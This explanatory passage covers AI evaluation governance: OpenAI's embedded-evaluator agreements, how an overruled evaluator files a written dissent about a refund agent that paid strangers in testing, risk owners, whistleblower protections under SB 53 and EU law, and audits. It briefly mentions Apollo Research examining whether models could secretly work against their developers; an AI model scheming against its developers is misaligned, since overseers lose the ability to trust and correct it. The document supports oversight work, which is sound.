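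On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of them. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

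OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its published findings, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee who tells the evaluators about an ignored warning therefore can't be sure that the public will hear of it.

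Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

Access also doesn't guarantee influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if findings have little effect on decisions. The terms Apollo has announced for its own work cover access and publication, not power over launches. An unfavourable public report could still embarrass a company into changing its plans, but teams are only just starting work, so it is too early to know how often that will happen.

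### What to do when overruled

An evaluator who loses an argument should first consider whether the other side is right. The product manager's figures for the refund agent are sound at today's level of fraud. Even if attempts rose tenfold and were all for store credit, the current version would lose about $12,000 a month, still less than staff approval would cost. The evaluator's case rests on the agreed limit, the harm to account holders, and the chance that someone will find and share wording that works much more often.

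If the evaluator still disagrees, the next step is a short written dissent before the launch:

> I disagree with launching the refund agent without staff approval. This version paid 4 of 400 strangers in our test, and we agreed that any wrong payment would mean requiring staff approval. I expect about five wrong refunds a month ($600) at today's level of fraud, but the number could rise sharply if the weakness becomes known. All four payments were in store credit, so I would withdraw my objection if we launched with card refunds only and added store credit once the account check is ready. If we go ahead as planned, please record who accepts this risk and when we will review it.

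In the dissent, the evaluator concedes the manager's strongest point and proposes a less demanding option than the one the manager rejected. The dissent also gives later readers an accurate record of what the company knew, which is a good reason to leave out insults and guesses about motives.

The company should then name a risk owner, the person who accepts the remaining risk. The head of the shop's customer operations would be a good choice, because that department will deal with the customers who lose money. The payments team's engineering lead shouldn't be the risk owner, because they own the fix but have no authority over the launch. The acceptance should have an end date and a trigger for review, such as the third wrong refund in a week. If no one senior will sign, the product manager may have less support than they thought.

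If the risk is serious and the risk owner's answer is inadequate, the evaluator can go to a safety committee or the board. Anthropic has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report a violation to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient will be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to update the board every quarter, and to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. Anthropic says that since February 2026 staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

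The violation channel doesn't cover every disagreement about a launch. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read an evaluator's objection and decide that the risk is acceptable, they have probably followed the policy, even if they are wrong, so the evaluator has no violation to report. It is still worth including the objection in the internal feedback on the Risk Report, because the board and the trust will receive that feedback.

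Evaluators can also refuse to put their names to a claim they believe is false. A company may be able to overrule their judgement about risk, but it has much less excuse for misreporting a test result. If a draft system card said a model "passed all safety tests" when it had failed one, the evaluator who wrote that test could ask for a correction and take the matter to legal staff.

### Protected disclosure and audits

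Reporting a concern outside the company is the last step, and the law protects it only under certain conditions. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many safety evaluators. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

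The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on this list, so an evaluator who plans to share confidential documents with either should speak to a lawyer first. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

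SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it, which may not be their best-known one. Anthropic complies through its Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also published a separate framework for legal requirements in May (OpenAI, 2026). An evaluator who suspects a violation should check which document contains the commitment, because breaching a voluntary policy may not break the law.

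The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered violations of its AI Act since 2 August 2026, and they protect contractors as well as employees. A fault in a refund agent is far from catastrophic, so the shop's evaluator would need a different protection. A California employee who reasonably believes the shop is breaking consumer law could rely on the state's general protection for people who report illegal conduct.

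Audits could reduce the need for employees to take such risks. In the White House accord of September 2026, the largest US developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an audit. Some legislators want to go further, and Illinois's SB 315 includes audit duties.

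About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't cover whether the decisions were right, so the reviewer could confirm that an evaluator's objection reached the chief executive but wouldn't say whether the chief executive should have listened.
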